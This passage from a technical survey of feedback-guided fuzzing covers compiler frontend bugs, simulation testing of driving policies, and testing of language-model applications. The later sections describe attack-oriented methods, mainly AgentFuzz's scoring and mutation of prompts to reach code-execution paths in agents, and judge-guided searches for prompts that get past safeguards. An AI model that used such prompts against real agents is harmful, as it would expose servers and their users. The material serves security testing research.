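All these tools focus mostly on operations and shapes. But a PyTorch model is a Python program, so PyTorch's compiler first has to turn it into a graph. A component called TorchDynamo does this by simulating the program and recording its tensor operations. Another component adds the calculations for training, and Inductor then optimises the result and generates code.

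*Demystifying Deep Learning Compiler Frontend Bugs* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines 123 TorchDynamo bugs that users reported and developers fixed. The table shows where the bugs occurred and, in its last column, signals that a fuzzer could record at each stage. Yuan and colleagues did not test these signals.

| Stage | What TorchDynamo does | Bugs | Possible signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Follows the Python program to build the graph | 57 | New combinations of Python instructions and object types |
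| Graph breaks | Returns to ordinary Python at code it cannot handle | 24 | Number of breaks and the reason for each |
| Side effects | Replays changes to variables outside the graph | 23 | Kinds of change replayed |
| Guards | Checks whether earlier compiled code is still suitable | 19 | Failed checks and recompilations |

Of the bugs, 32 involved custom classes and 16 involved containers such as lists. A generator that only connects tensor operations is unlikely to trigger either kind, however many tensor shapes it tries. In one case, a class defined its own rule for when two objects are equal, but the compiled program did not apply that rule when it evaluated "not equal". The program could therefore take the wrong branch even though its tensor operations were correct.

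Graph breaks can make a passing test misleading. If TorchDynamo cannot handle a line of Python, it breaks the graph there, compiling the code before the line and running the line itself as ordinary Python. A fuzzer that compares only the final results may count the whole model as compiled, although some of it never reached Inductor. Recording the breaks would reveal these cases, and a fuzzer could favour programs that cause a new type of break.

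A fuzzer needs a different signal for guards, the checks TorchDynamo runs before reusing compiled code. TorchDynamo compiles a program under assumptions, such as a tensor's shape, and the guards check that those assumptions still hold. One reported model added 1 to a counter each time it ran. TorchDynamo treated the counter's value as fixed, so the guard kept failing and TorchDynamo had to recompile the model repeatedly. In a case like this, the output can be correct in every run and code coverage may stop changing after the first few, but the number of recompilations would keep rising.

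The oracle also needs to check more than the model's output. If a compiled program fails to update a global variable, the returned tensor may still be right, and only comparing the variables after the run would catch the mistake. In the study, 88 bugs caused crashes, 28 caused inconsistent behaviour and seven caused timeouts. Silent errors are probably undercounted, because users are less likely to notice and report them.

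Yuan and colleagues used the causes of the old bugs to look for new ones. They divided the causes into 17 groups, plus a remainder too varied to group, and had GPT-5 write ten short programs for each of the 17. They ran every program with and without the compiler on a newer version of PyTorch. Of the 170 programs, 23 exposed new bugs, and developers had confirmed 15 of these. This is a high rate for tests written without run-time feedback, partly because many earlier fixes covered only the reported case and left similar bugs open. The method found nothing in about half of the groups. Each program had to be short and self-contained, which excluded bugs that need several source files, an outside library or a particular GPU.

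Testing tools are also starting to use this kind of knowledge on the later stages. Yuan and colleagues list OATest (2025) and WhiteFox as tools that use language models to work out what a compiler's optimisations do by analysing its source code.

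## How do simulator states guide the testing of driving systems and learned policies?

Testers run the whole driving system in a simulator and use what happens on the simulated road as feedback. A fuzzer can test a compiled model by checking the numbers it returns, but a driving system makes decisions many times a second, and each decision changes what its sensors record next. A single wrong output may do no harm, and a crash can result from dozens of slightly poor decisions.

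### Tests that unfold over time

The test input is a scenario, which fixes the road, the weather, and the starting positions and speeds of the car under test and the vehicles around it. The simulator advances in small steps, often 20 per simulated second. At each step it generates camera images and other sensor data, the driving system responds with steering, throttle and brake commands, and the simulator moves every vehicle. The run ends when the car reaches its destination, crashes or runs out of time. The simulator records positions, speeds, distances and collisions during the run, and often a reward, a running score of how well the policy is doing.

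Other learned policies fit the same scheme. For a walking robot, the input can be the order of flat ground, stairs and stumps ahead of it, and a failure is a fall.

The oracle has to judge the whole run. Pang, Yuan and Wang (2021) showed this in *MDPFuzz* with a driving model that had won part of a competition in CARLA, a widely used open-source simulator. They ran the model 1,000 times for 100 frames each and forced the steering fully left or right in randomly chosen frames. With one forced frame per run, the car recovered every time. With 10% of the frames forced, 2.3% of the runs ended in a collision, and with half forced, 11.5% did. An oracle that compares single outputs, as oracles for image models do, would have reported errors in all these runs.

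Pang and colleagues also mutate only the starting state. If a fuzzer changed only frame 50, other cars would suddenly jump to new positions, and testers would learn little about real driving from a resulting crash. However, mutating only the starting state can miss faults that are triggered by an unexpected event partway through the run.

### Scoring how close a run came to a crash

The simplest danger signal is the smallest distance during the run between the tested car and anything else, such as a van merging in front of it from the next lane.

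| Test | Change | Smallest distance | Fuzzer's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | None | 8 m | Keeps it as the starting point |
| 1 | From the seed, the van merges farther ahead | 11 m | Discards it |
| 2 | From the seed, the van merges closer | 3 m | Keeps it |
| 3 | From test 2, the van also brakes after merging | 0 m | Reports a collision |

A fuzzer that reads only the collision record cannot tell test 1 from test 2. The distance serves the same purpose as the margin between classes in an image classifier. *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Amini, Naseri and Nejati, 2023) uses it as one of four scores. The others measure unintended lane departures, the distance to fixed objects and the distance left to the destination.

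AV-Fuzzer, a tool from 2020, accounts for speed as well as distance. Its score is the free distance ahead of the car minus the distance the car needs to stop. With braking at 8 metres per second squared, a car at 10 metres per second needs about 6.3 metres to stop, so with 8 metres free it scores about 1.8. A car at 2 metres per second needs only 0.25 metres, so with 3 metres free it scores 2.75. The second car is safer despite its smaller gap, so a fuzzer that used only distance would build on the wrong scenario.

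AV-Fuzzer mutates the manoeuvres of the other vehicles. It combines the lowest-scoring scenarios, searches more closely around promising ones, and restarts from very different scenarios to avoid finding the same crash repeatedly. On Apollo, Baidu's driving system, it found five types of safety violation, while the techniques it was compared with found at most two.

A car can also lose control with nobody near it, and a distance score does not detect that risk. DriveFuzz (2022) therefore scores driving quality. It deducts points for hard acceleration, hard braking, sharp turns, skidding and passing too close to others, then creates new tests from the scenarios with the worst driving. It found 30 new bugs in two driving systems, Autoware and CARLA's Behavior Agent. It also found three in CARLA itself, so a failure in simulation can come from the simulator rather than the driving system.

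### How MDPFuzz recognises an unfamiliar run

A search guided only by danger tends to stay near the first dangerous situation it finds. Once the merging van has caused one collision, small changes to its path will cause many more. Novelty signals favour runs that differ from earlier ones, which is meant to steer the fuzzer towards other situations.

MDPFuzz, the tool by Pang and colleagues, combines both kinds of signal. Its danger signal is the total reward, which a driving policy typically gains for progress towards its destination and loses for collisions, red lights and speeding. MDPFuzz keeps a mutated starting state if its run earns less reward than its parent's run did. This works for any policy with a reward and needs no hand-made distance score. But a car waiting safely behind a slow lorry may also earn little reward.

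Its novelty signal estimates how common a sequence of states is among the runs so far. Comparing a new run with every stored one took 54 seconds with 1,000 stored runs, so MDPFuzz fits two smooth probability distributions instead, one to single states and one to pairs of consecutive states. It multiplies the density of the first state by a factor for each step:

```
density of a run = p(s₀) × p(s₀, s₁)/p(s₀) × p(s₁, s₂)/p(s₁) × ...
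```

Each fraction measures how common the next state is, given the current one. Pang and colleagues assume that the future depends only on the current state, not on how the system got there, so the density of a run is the density of its first state multiplied by these fractions. If the first state has a density of 0.5 and the next two fractions are 0.4 and 0.1, the density of the run is 0.02. If both fractions are 0.1, it is 0.005. Only the second run counts as new, because its density is below the threshold of 0.01. MDPFuzz then updates its distributions, so a similar run will get a higher density next time. The calculation takes about a quarter of a second, regardless of how many runs came before.

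MDPFuzz uses sensitivity to choose the next seed. It measures a seed's sensitivity by shifting the starting state slightly, running the policy one extra time and dividing the change in reward by the size of the shift. If a shift of 0.5 changes the reward of one seed from 40 to 30 and that of another from 40 to 39, their sensitivities are 20 and 2, and MDPFuzz is ten times as likely to pick the first.

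In 12 hours, MDPFuzz found on average between 81 and 162 crashes on each of five policies. It found fewer when Pang and colleagues ran it without the density signal. On ACAS Xu, a set of neural networks that steer aircraft away from each other, the version without density found almost nothing new after four hours because it ran out of seeds whose reward it could lower. The full version found 37 more crashes in the remaining eight hours. Pang and colleagues called the comparison strong evidence for the density signal.

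### The replication of MDPFuzz

Mazouni and Gotlieb (2024), in *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, could not rerun that comparison from the published code, because it lacked most of the version without density. That version existed only for the walking robot, and even there it calculated the densities and then ignored them. When Mazouni and Gotlieb asked about the missing versions, Pang and colleagues suggested changing the one condition that decides which inputs to keep. Mazouni and Gotlieb suspect that the original comparison used this shortcut. If so, the version without density used much of its 12 hours to calculate densities it did not need.

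The code also contained bugs. In Coop Navi, a game in which three agents must reach landmarks without colliding, the fuzzer stored a reference to each starting state instead of a copy. The stored state then changed as the game ran, so the corpus filled with finished or crashed games. The same program created the shifted starting states needed to measure sensitivity but never ran them. In the walking-robot test, about 20% of the mutations changed nothing. The density calculation differed from the published formula by capping each factor at 1. Several settings also differed from the paper's, though Pang and colleagues confirmed the original values.

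Mazouni and Gotlieb first repaired this code, added the missing versions and repeated the experiment. The version without density now found more crashes than the full MDPFuzz on three of the four tasks, all but CARLA. On those three, it ran as many tests in under six hours as the full version ran in twelve. When they left the Coop Navi bugs in, the full version did better on that task, as in the original paper. This suggests that the bugs were already present when Pang and colleagues ran their evaluation.

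They then rewrote both versions from the published algorithm, added three tasks and included random testing. Every method had the same budget of 5,000 tests, so a faster method could not run more of them. They repeated each experiment five times, or three times for CARLA.

| Task | What the policy does | Crashes found without density, compared with full MDPFuzz |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | Steers an aircraft away from others | 175% more |
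| CARLA | Drives a car in traffic | 33% more |
| Bipedal Walker | Walks over obstacles | Little difference |
| Coop Navi | Moves three agents to landmarks | Little difference |
| Cart Pole | Balances a pole on a cart | Little difference |
| Taxi | Carries passengers on a grid | Little difference |
| Lunar Lander | Lands a spacecraft | Little difference |

Both versions beat random testing on every task except Lunar Lander, so reward and sensitivity together appear to be useful. Lunar Lander was also the hardest task, with failures from only about 0.5% of starting states. A map of four million starting states showed that these failures cluster in places, which should have helped a fuzzer that builds on earlier inputs but did not.

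Calculating densities more than doubled the total running time on every task except CARLA, where the simulation is so slow that the extra work made little difference to the total.

Mazouni and Gotlieb tried three density thresholds and 20 combinations of the other two parameters to check whether poor settings explained the result. None made the density signal worthwhile. The threshold had little effect because most densities were either close to zero or very large, which is likely when many steps are multiplied together. A hundred factors of 0.9 give about 0.00003, and a hundred factors of 1.1 give about 14,000, so thresholds of 0.01 and 1 will sort most runs the same way.

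Mazouni and Gotlieb therefore do not recommend MDPFuzz's coverage model and suggest the simpler fuzzer that uses reward and sensitivity. Their result is strong because both fuzzers ran the same number of tests, which shows that the densities failed to lead to more crashes, in addition to being slow to calculate. The results for CARLA are less settled. The density signal helped with the repaired original code but hurt with the new code, and each result rests on three runs in a simulator whose randomness the researchers could not fully control. The replication also leaves open whether other novelty signals do better.

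### Curiosity as a novelty signal

CureFuzz, which He, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process*, built on the same tasks, replaces the density with a cheaper measure from reinforcement learning. It uses two small neural networks. The first has random weights that never change. CureFuzz trains the second to reproduce the first one's output on every state it encounters, and the remaining error is the curiosity score:

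```
curiosity of a state = (output of fixed network − output of trained network)²
curiosity of a run   = average over all its states
```

If the fixed network outputs 0.7 for an unfamiliar state and the trained network outputs 0.2, the curiosity is 0.25. After training on similar states, the trained network may output 0.65, and the curiosity drops to 0.0025. The fixed network's output is only an arbitrary target, which the trained network learns to match best for the kinds of state it has seen most often.

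CureFuzz keeps a run if its curiosity is above a threshold or its reward is below the parent's. It picks seeds in proportion to a score that combines three measurements, with α, β and γ as weights:

```
score = e^(−α × reward) + e^(β × curiosity) + γ × sensitivity
```

Sensitivity here is the distance between the final states of two runs that started almost identically. In CARLA, the whole process takes about 0.008 seconds per test, compared with 0.855 seconds for MDPFuzz.

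He et al. tested two driving models in CARLA, one trained by trial and error (reinforcement learning) and one trained to copy an expert (imitation learning). They ran each fuzzer for 12 hours and averaged the results over five repetitions.

| Policy | MDPFuzz | CureFuzz without curiosity | CureFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, reinforcement learning | 120 | 46 | 295 |
| CARLA, imitation learning | 86 | 53 | 181 |
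| ACAS Xu | 183 | 46 | 268 |
| Coop Navi | 52 | 29 | 85 |
| Bipedal Walker | 126 | 367 | 658 |

The full CureFuzz found 1.8 to 6.4 times as many crashes as the version without curiosity. The two versions should run at nearly the same speed, so speed cannot explain the difference.

But the version without curiosity seems to be a weak baseline. It did worse than MDPFuzz on four of the five policies, whereas Mazouni and Gotlieb found that a fuzzer with only reward and sensitivity did at least as well as MDPFuzz. This may be because CureFuzz measures sensitivity differently, or because removing one of three terms from a weighted score can upset the balance of the others. The CureFuzz study also used the MDPFuzz code that Pang and colleagues had released, so bugs in that code may have affected MDPFuzz's results. Curiosity is the more promising of the two novelty signals, but none of these studies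 compared it with the simple fuzzer that Mazouni and Gotlieb recommend.

### Hundreds of crashes of a few kinds

Crashes, like misclassified images, can be near-copies of one another, so He and colleagues divided each dimension of the state space into equal bins and counted all crashes in the same grid cell as one. On ACAS Xu, even with 100 bins per dimension, CureFuzz's 268 crashes fell into only 17 cells and MDPFuzz's 183 fell into nine.

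The number of distinct crashes depends heavily on the grid. The 295 crashes of the first CARLA model fill 10 cells with five bins per dimension, 30 with ten bins and 89 with a hundred. He and colleagues used no bins for the walking robot and counted every crash as distinct. The number of cells also doesn't show how many causes there are, because two crashes a few centimetres apart can fall in different cells, and one mistake in the policy can cause crashes across the map.

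The same grid can measure how much of the state space a fuzzer has visited, much as AFL's table measures code coverage. Higher coverage did not always go with more crashes. On Coop Navi, a method called G-Model visited about a third as many cells as CureFuzz but found 185 crashes to CureFuzz's 85. Most of G-Model's crashes happened near the edge of the playing field, while CureFuzz's were more spread out. A developer who wants to know whether the agents collide in many situations may therefore prefer CureFuzz's results.

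Repairing the policy also tests whether the crashes are useful. Pang and colleagues labelled the crash sequences from ACAS Xu with the right actions and retrained the networks on these and on ordinary sequences. A new 12-hour campaign with MDPFuzz found 29 crashes, down from 139, and the average reward on 3,000 ordinary starts stayed the same. This shows that the failures shared a pattern the networks could learn. But MDPFuzz found both the crashes used for retraining and those counted afterwards, so it may have missed other kinds of failure both times.

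### Crashes that no driver could avoid

If another car rams the tested car from behind, the simulator records a collision, but the driving system may not be at fault. A fuzzer that controls the traffic and follows a danger score is likely to produce such scenes because collisions raise the score.

Suppose the tested car is travelling at 20 metres per second when another car cuts in at a steady 10. If the tested car brakes at 8 metres per second squared, it gains 10² / (2 × 8) ≈ 6.3 metres on the other car before their speeds match. With a gap of 3 metres, braking cannot prevent a crash. With a gap of 10 metres, it can, provided the tested car reacts within about 0.4 seconds. If the car crashes in both cases, the simulator reports two collisions, but only the second was avoidable and so indicates a fault in the driving system.

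Pang and colleagues count a crash as a bug only if an ideal policy could have avoided it from the same start. They try to guarantee this by restricting the inputs. In CARLA, the tested car starts at rest and the other vehicles, they say, will not cause a crash, so stopping is always safe. In the walking test, they put flat ground between obstacles. These restrictions make it likely that most of the crashes were avoidable, but they limit the tests to fairly mild scenarios, and the driving results depend on the other vehicles not causing crashes.

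Another approach is to look for evidence in the policy's own behaviour, and He and colleagues describe two oracles that do this. One reports a bug if a different policy does better from the same start. The other is a metamorphic relation, which reports a bug if the policy succeeds in one situation but fails in an easier one. For example, a car that gets through a junction with five other vehicles should also get through after the tester removes one. Both oracles can miss bugs. A crash may have been avoidable even if no available policy does better.

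### Simulators that give different results

A fuzzer for images can run hundreds of tests per second. MDPFuzz ran about one every 12 seconds in CARLA, and larger set-ups take minutes per test. With so few tests, each result matters, but the tests are often flaky, meaning that the result changes when the tester runs the same scenario again.

*On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* had already reported in 2021 that vehicles in CARLA take noticeably different paths in repeated runs. Amini and colleagues measured how often this changes a test's verdict. They generated 1,000 random tests for each of five set-ups (100 for the slowest) and ran each test ten times. The driving systems they tested included the modular Pylot, which has separate networks for tasks such as detecting objects, and the end-to-end Transfuser, in which a single network turns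 sensor data into driving commands.

| Set-up | Minutes per run | Tests that both passed and failed, depending on the requirement |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA with its built-in driver | 1.5 | 4% to 16% |
| CARLA with Pylot | 5.6 | 0% to 6% |
| CARLA with Transfuser | 12 | 0% to 40% |
| BeamNG with its built-in driver | 2 | 22% to 74% |
| BeamNG, keeping to the lane on an empty road | 1 | 1% |

Tests that cover only lane keeping seem to be the most repeatable. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) found 1% to 5% of its tests flaky and discarded them.

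In *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin ran a newer end-to-end model, TransFuser++, ten times on each of 220 standard CARLA scenarios. The number of safety violations changed between runs in 96 of them (43.6%). This test is stricter than Amini and colleagues' because a scenario in which the car fails every run still counts as flaky if, for example, some runs have one collision and others have two. The counts of vehicle collisions and of driving too slowly varied most. In one scenario, a car cut in from the right. In some runs it got ahead of the tested car and caused a severe crash, and in others it stayed behind and the tested car recovered.

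Osikowicz and colleagues traced the differences mainly to the simulator. In 217 of the 220 scenarios, two runs already differed within the first three sets of sensor data, which suggests that the cause is how CARLA sets up a scene. They also report that the similarity of two runs drops below 10% within 12 seconds. Small differences are enough to produce this drop, because their measure multiplies the similarities of all sensor readings and actions so far. Twelve seconds contain 480 of these, so an average similarity of 99.5% would bring the product down to 9%.

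Another simulator, MetaDrive, was flaky in only 3 of 1,000 scenarios. MetaDrive is simpler than CARLA and has no pedestrians, but Osikowicz and colleagues also had to use a different driving policy in it, so the simulator may not account for the whole difference.

Flaky results distort a fuzzer's choices as well as misleading the people who read its reports. Suppose a seed's smallest distance is 5 metres in every run, while a variant's ranges from 3 to 9 metres and averages 6. If the fuzzer runs the variant once and gets 4 metres, it keeps the variant as an improvement, even though the variant is safer on average. A fuzzer that rewards novelty can also wrongly count this variation as new behaviour, as it can with noisy activations.

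Rerunning each test helps but is slow. At 12 minutes per run, a 12-hour campaign can cover 60 scenarios, or only six if each needs ten runs. Amini and colleagues trained classifiers to predict from a single run which tests are flaky, so that testers can repeat only those. The classifiers' F1 scores, which combine missed cases and false alarms, were 82% to 96%. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) instead runs each test in more than one simulator and prioritizes results that match across simulators. That should remove many false alarms, but it could also remove a real fault that only one simulator is detailed enough to reveal.

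Discarding flaky tests is probably a mistake. Amini and colleagues examined videos of 40 flaky cases. In 28 of them, every run looked like normal driving with small differences, such as a car that hit a bicycle in one run and just missed it in another. In 11, the car or its surroundings became unstable, such as when the car began to spin. Only one case was physically impossible, with the street disappearing under the car. Real traffic varies too, so a crash in two runs out of ten can be a real fault, and testers should report how often it happens.

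### Policies that follow instructions

Some newer robot policies generate actions from a written instruction and the camera image. Like language models, they can add randomness of their own. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) includes such a policy among its three test systems and notes that it may choose different actions given the same instruction and starting scene.

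A fuzzer for these policies can mutate the wording of an instruction as well as the scene. A natural metamorphic relation is that "pick up the red cup" and "grab the red cup" should work equally well. Testing this relation requires repeated runs, because the policy might succeed once and fail once even with identical wording. If it succeeds nine times out of ten with one wording and twice out of ten with the other, the wording very probably matters. This comparison takes 20 runs for a single pair of instructions.

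### From the simulator to the road

A failure that occurs in every simulated run may not occur on a real vehicle, because simulated cameras have less noise or different noise and simulated tyres only approximate real ones. He and colleagues warn that this gap can produce crashes that would never happen on a road and can leave real faults that the simulator cannot trigger. A danger signal is subject to both errors, because the fuzzer follows distances and speeds that the simulator calculates.

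Researchers can measure the gap between simulated and real driving by repeating the same scenarios with more and more real equipment. *A Multi Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* tests a modular and an end-to-end driving system this way, using a small physical vehicle and a digital copy of it. Its four set-ups are pure simulation, the real vehicle connected to a simulator, a mix of real and virtual surroundings, and fully real driving. Physical runs are too slow and risky for a fuzzer's main loop, but a tester can use them to check a few of the failures that a simulator has reproduced several times.

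## What can a fuzzer learn from a language model's responses?

A fuzzer for driving software can read every position and speed from the simulator. A tester who reaches a language model through a company's web service usually gets only the text of the response, so they can't measure activation coverage. Some services also return token probabilities, which show how likely the model was to pick each word or piece of a word. If the model is part of an agent, a program that lets it call tools such as a web search or a calculator, the tester may also have a record of those calls.

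When the right answer is short, such as "Paris", the fuzzer can use the model's probability for that answer as feedback, just as it would use a classifier's confidence. Probabilities are less useful for long answers, because a model can phrase a correct answer in many ways. A fuzzer can also use a judge's score, a change in the answer after a rewording, the novelty of a response, or the record of tool calls.

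### A judge's score

The simplest judge labels each response "pass" or "fail". This is enough for an oracle, but the fuzzer can't tell from it whether a variant came closer to causing a failure. A judge that grades responses from 0 to 10 can guide a search as a classifier's margin does. If any grade below 5 is a failure and a variant lowers the grade from 9 to 6, the fuzzer can keep that variant and mutate it further.

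*STELLAR* (2026), a framework for testing applications built on language models, uses grades to guide its search. In one application, a judge rates each response on three aspects, and the search uses a weighted sum of the ratings as feedback. STELLAR found more failures than random and combinatorial testing in safety tests of six models and in a second study. However, if the same judge guides a search and counts the failures, some of the additional failures may be the judge's mistakes. Researchers also use judge-guided fuzzing to look for prompts that get past a model's safeguards.

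### Answers that change with the wording

A metamorphic relation can replace the judge for some tasks. The most common example for language models is that paraphrasing a question should not change the answer. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) collected 191 relations from earlier research and ran 36 of them on three models, in 561,297 groups of tests. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) reports that in the same experiment, the models broke the relations 18% of the time on average, and up to 80% of the time for individual relations.

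Some of these violations are false alarms, which both papers describe as a persistent problem. A model that rates "the film was not bad" as neutral and "the film was good" as positive has broken the relation, but both ratings may be right.

A tester can get a graded signal from paraphrases by asking each version of a question several times. If the model answers correctly in 19 of 20 runs with the original wording, 15 with one paraphrase and 8 with another, the fuzzer can favor the paraphrases that produce fewer correct answers. This takes 20 times as many responses as asking each version once.

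### Responses unlike earlier ones

An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings usually get similar lists. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) used these lists to count how many different answers models gave to open-ended questions, treating two responses as the same if the distance between their lists was below a threshold. A fuzzer could keep a prompt if its response is far from all earlier ones by this measure, as TensorFuzz does with activations.

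As with activations, a response can be new without being wrong, or wrong without being new. Asked for the capital of Australia, a model might answer "Canberra" or "Sydney", and the two embeddings may be close because both are Australian cities. A correct answer with a paragraph of history may be far from both. A fuzzer that had already seen "Canberra" would then discard "Sydney" and keep the long correct answer.

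A fuzzer may also find fewer novel responses as models improve. *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (2026) reports that models with higher scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of general capability, tended to give more similar responses. The correlation between a model's score and the average distance among its responses was −0.59.

Some testers instead measure the distance between prompts, which they can do before getting a response. *Adaptive Testing for LLM-Based Applications* (2025) tested 46 prompt templates with inputs chosen to differ from earlier ones, and found more failures within a fixed budget. *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (2026) combines a score for the response with the prompt's distance from the nearest known failure, so near-copies of known failures score lower.

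### Records of tool calls

A fuzzer can use an agent's sequence of tool calls as a kind of coverage. *VeriGrey* (2026) wraps each tool in a small function that logs the tool's name and arguments. Suppose an agent that summarises meetings normally reads a file and then writes a summary. If a new prompt makes it read the file, look up a contact and send an email, the fuzzer can keep that prompt, even if the final text looks ordinary.

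The tester must decide how much of each tool call to compare. If every new file name counts as new coverage, nearly every prompt will enter the corpus, which is the "flooded feedback" that DeepHunter describes. If only tool names count, the fuzzer can't distinguish reading a public file from reading a private one.

### Rainbow Teaming's grid of questions

A search that follows any of these signals can get stuck on one type of failure. In *Rainbow Teaming*, Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024) counter this with an archive, a corpus arranged as a grid that keeps only the best prompt for each combination of traits. In one application, they looked for trivia questions that Llama 2-chat 7B, a small and now old model, answers wrongly. The grid covers ten topics, four question words (who, what, when and where) and ten length ranges, which makes 400 cells, although the paper's list of settings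 gives an archive size of 100.

Each round works as follows:

1. The program picks a stored question at random and chooses a cell for the new question, favouring cells with low scores.
2. A language model rewrites the question to fit the new cell's topic, question word and length. The program discards the result if it is too similar to the original.
3. The small model and a larger one, Llama 2-chat 70B, both answer the question.
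4. A judge decides whether the question is factual and objective, and whether the larger model's answer is better. If so, the question enters the cell with a score of 1. If not, it enters with a score of 0.1, but only if the cell is empty.

One question asked for the name of the ship in "Moby-Dick". The small model answered "USS Enterprise" and the larger one "Pequod", so the question scored 1. A later round could turn it into a short "who" question about food. Questions that score 0.1 can also be starting points for later ones, but they get that score for filling an empty cell, not for getting close to a wrong answer.

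Samvelyan and colleagues compared Rainbow Teaming with a version that wrote every question from scratch. Rainbow Teaming filled 97% of the grid with an average score of 0.91, and the other version filled 90% with an average of 0.79. Because every stored question scores either 1 or 0.1, these averages imply that about 90% and 77% of the stored questions were successes. This is good evidence for building on earlier questions, but it does not show what the grid contributes, since both versions used one.

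The successes also depend on the larger model being right. In one, the question was where someone first proposed "the famous equation" for the strength of a celestial body's gravitational pull. The small model answered "Galileo", which is not a place, and the larger one answered "Cambridge". The question doesn't identify the equation, so a stricter judge would have rejected it as vague.

### ToolFuzz: faults in tools and their documentation

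An agent's model learns how to use a tool from the tool's documentation, so a gap in the documentation can cause wrong answers even when the tool's code works. *ToolFuzz* (Milev, Balunović and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that searches PubMed, a database of medical papers. When asked for papers from 2020, the agent added "2020" to its search terms, and the tool returned a paper from 2024. PubMed has a special syntax for dates, but the tool's documentation did not mention it. After the researchers added it to the documentation, the agent found a paper from the right year.

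ToolFuzz looks for two kinds of fault. The first is a prompt that makes the tool raise an error, which is easy to detect. The second is a prompt that leads to a wrong answer. To find these, ToolFuzz writes several versions of a request that should mean the same thing, for example by replacing "San Francisco" with "SF". It runs the agent on all of them and makes three checks:

- whether the agent passed the same arguments to the tool each time
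- whether the outputs were the same
- whether the agent's answers resemble the majority answer of a language model asked the same questions, with a judge rating the similarity from 1 to 10

ToolFuzz checks an agent with a metamorphic relation, a record of tool calls and a judge, and reports a fault only if the agent fails all three checks. This reduces false alarms, but an agent that makes the same mistake with every wording of a prompt will pass the first two checks, so ToolFuzz will miss the mistake.

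Milev and colleagues compared ToolFuzz with two simpler methods, in which a language model writes test prompts from either the tool's documentation alone or the documentation and source code. To detect wrong answers, both methods use a judge that receives only the prompt and the response.

| Method | Prompts tried for wrong answers | Reported | Real | Prompts tried for tool errors | Distinct tool errors |
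|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToolFuzz | 2,521 | 1,156 | 622 | 3,297 | 41 |
| Documentation only | 7,308 | 124 | 11 | 28,824 | 38 |
| Documentation and source code | 9,701 | 178 | 15 | 20,440 | 42 |

ToolFuzz was far better at finding wrong answers, although 46% of its wrong-answer reports were false. It found about as many distinct tool errors as the other methods, with far fewer prompts. One gap in the documentation can make many prompts fail, so the 622 real cases come from fewer than 622 separate faults.

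Milev and colleagues also gave the failing prompts to a language model and had it rewrite the documentation of a tool that runs terminal commands. This raised the agent's success rate on file-management tasks from 21.5% to 30.4%. Rewriting without the failing prompts raised it only to 25.4%.

### AgentFuzz: unsafe paths from prompt to code

Some agents pass text from the language model directly to a sensitive operation, such as running code or querying a database. If a user's prompt can control that text, the user may be able to take over the server. Liu, Zhang and colleagues built AgentFuzz to find such faults (*Make Agent Defeat Agent*, 2025). Another tool, also called AgentFuzz, tests agents trained by reinforcement learning.

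AgentFuzz first searches the agent's source code for sensitive operations and traces the chain of function calls that leads to each one. The names in this chain usually indicate what the code is for. If a function called "calculator" leads to one that evaluates expressions, a language model can infer that a request to calculate something should reach the second function. AgentFuzz uses requests like this as its first prompts.

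It then runs each prompt and records which functions the agent calls. To choose the next prompt to mutate, it computes a score:

```
score = 0.5 × match + 0.5 × (1 / distance)
        − 0.2 × (times this prompt was chosen)
        − 0.1 × (times its call chain was chosen)
```

The match is a language model's rating, from 0 to 10, of how closely the functions that ran correspond to the target's purpose. The distance is the number of steps in the code between the nearest function that ran and the sensitive operation. If AgentFuzz can't find a path, it treats the distance as infinite, so the term that depends on it is zero.

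Suppose prompt A has a match of 8 but no known path, and prompt B has a match of 3 and a distance of 2. Their scores are 4 and 1.75, so AgentFuzz mutates A first. If both belong to the same call chain, each time AgentFuzz chooses A, A's score drops by 0.3 and B's by 0.1. After twelve choices, A's score is 0.4 and B's is 0.55, so AgentFuzz switches to B. The language model's match rating can add up to 5 points, while a distance of one step adds only 0.5, so the rating mostly determines the order.

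AgentFuzz mutates prompts in two ways. One rewords the request so that the agent picks the right tool. The other works out what value the code requires and changes the matching part of the prompt. Its oracle checks whether a harmless test value placed in the prompt reaches the sensitive operation.

Liu and colleagues ran AgentFuzz on 20 popular open-source agents. It reported 34 vulnerabilities in 14 of the agents, and all 34 were real. LLMSmith, an earlier tool that only analyses source code, found ten of these and raised 332 false alarms.

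| Version of AgentFuzz | Vulnerabilities found |
|---|---|
| Full version | 34 |
| Without the match rating | 27 |
| Random choice of prompts | 26 |
| Without mutation | 25 |
| With generic starting prompts | 19 |

Feedback accounts for 8 of the 34 vulnerabilities, and good starting prompts for 15. Distance alone was hardly better than random choice, so most of the benefit of feedback probably comes from the match rating. The agents and the fuzzer both used language models, and the paper does not report repeated runs, so differences of one or two vulnerabilities could be due to chance.

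AgentFuzz probably missed some faults. Liu and colleagues examined 83 of the sensitive operations it had not reported and found one vulnerability, which took two prompts in the same conversation to trigger. At that rate, the roughly 800 unreported operations would include about ten more, but an estimate based on a single case is very rough.

Other fuzzers for agents also avoid relying on a judge to decide whether a run fails. *ToFu* (2026) uses a language model to help adapt general security checks to a particular tool, but the finished check determines the result. *Autonomy Comes with Costs* describes AgentDoS, which looks for prompts that make an agent use excessive resources. AgentDoS found 36 vulnerabilities in 16 of 20 agents. Such checks suit failures that leave a trace in the program, but they can't determine whether a written answer is true or polite.

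### Failures that come and go

Language models usually choose each token partly at random, so the same prompt can succeed once and fail the next time. *AgentAssay* (2026) points out that an agent may also choose different tools, and that a single failure may be noise. If a prompt fails with probability *p* in each run, the chance of at least one failure in *n* independent runs is:

```
1 − (1 − p)ⁿ
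```

For a failure that occurs 5% of the time:

| Runs | Chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 40% |
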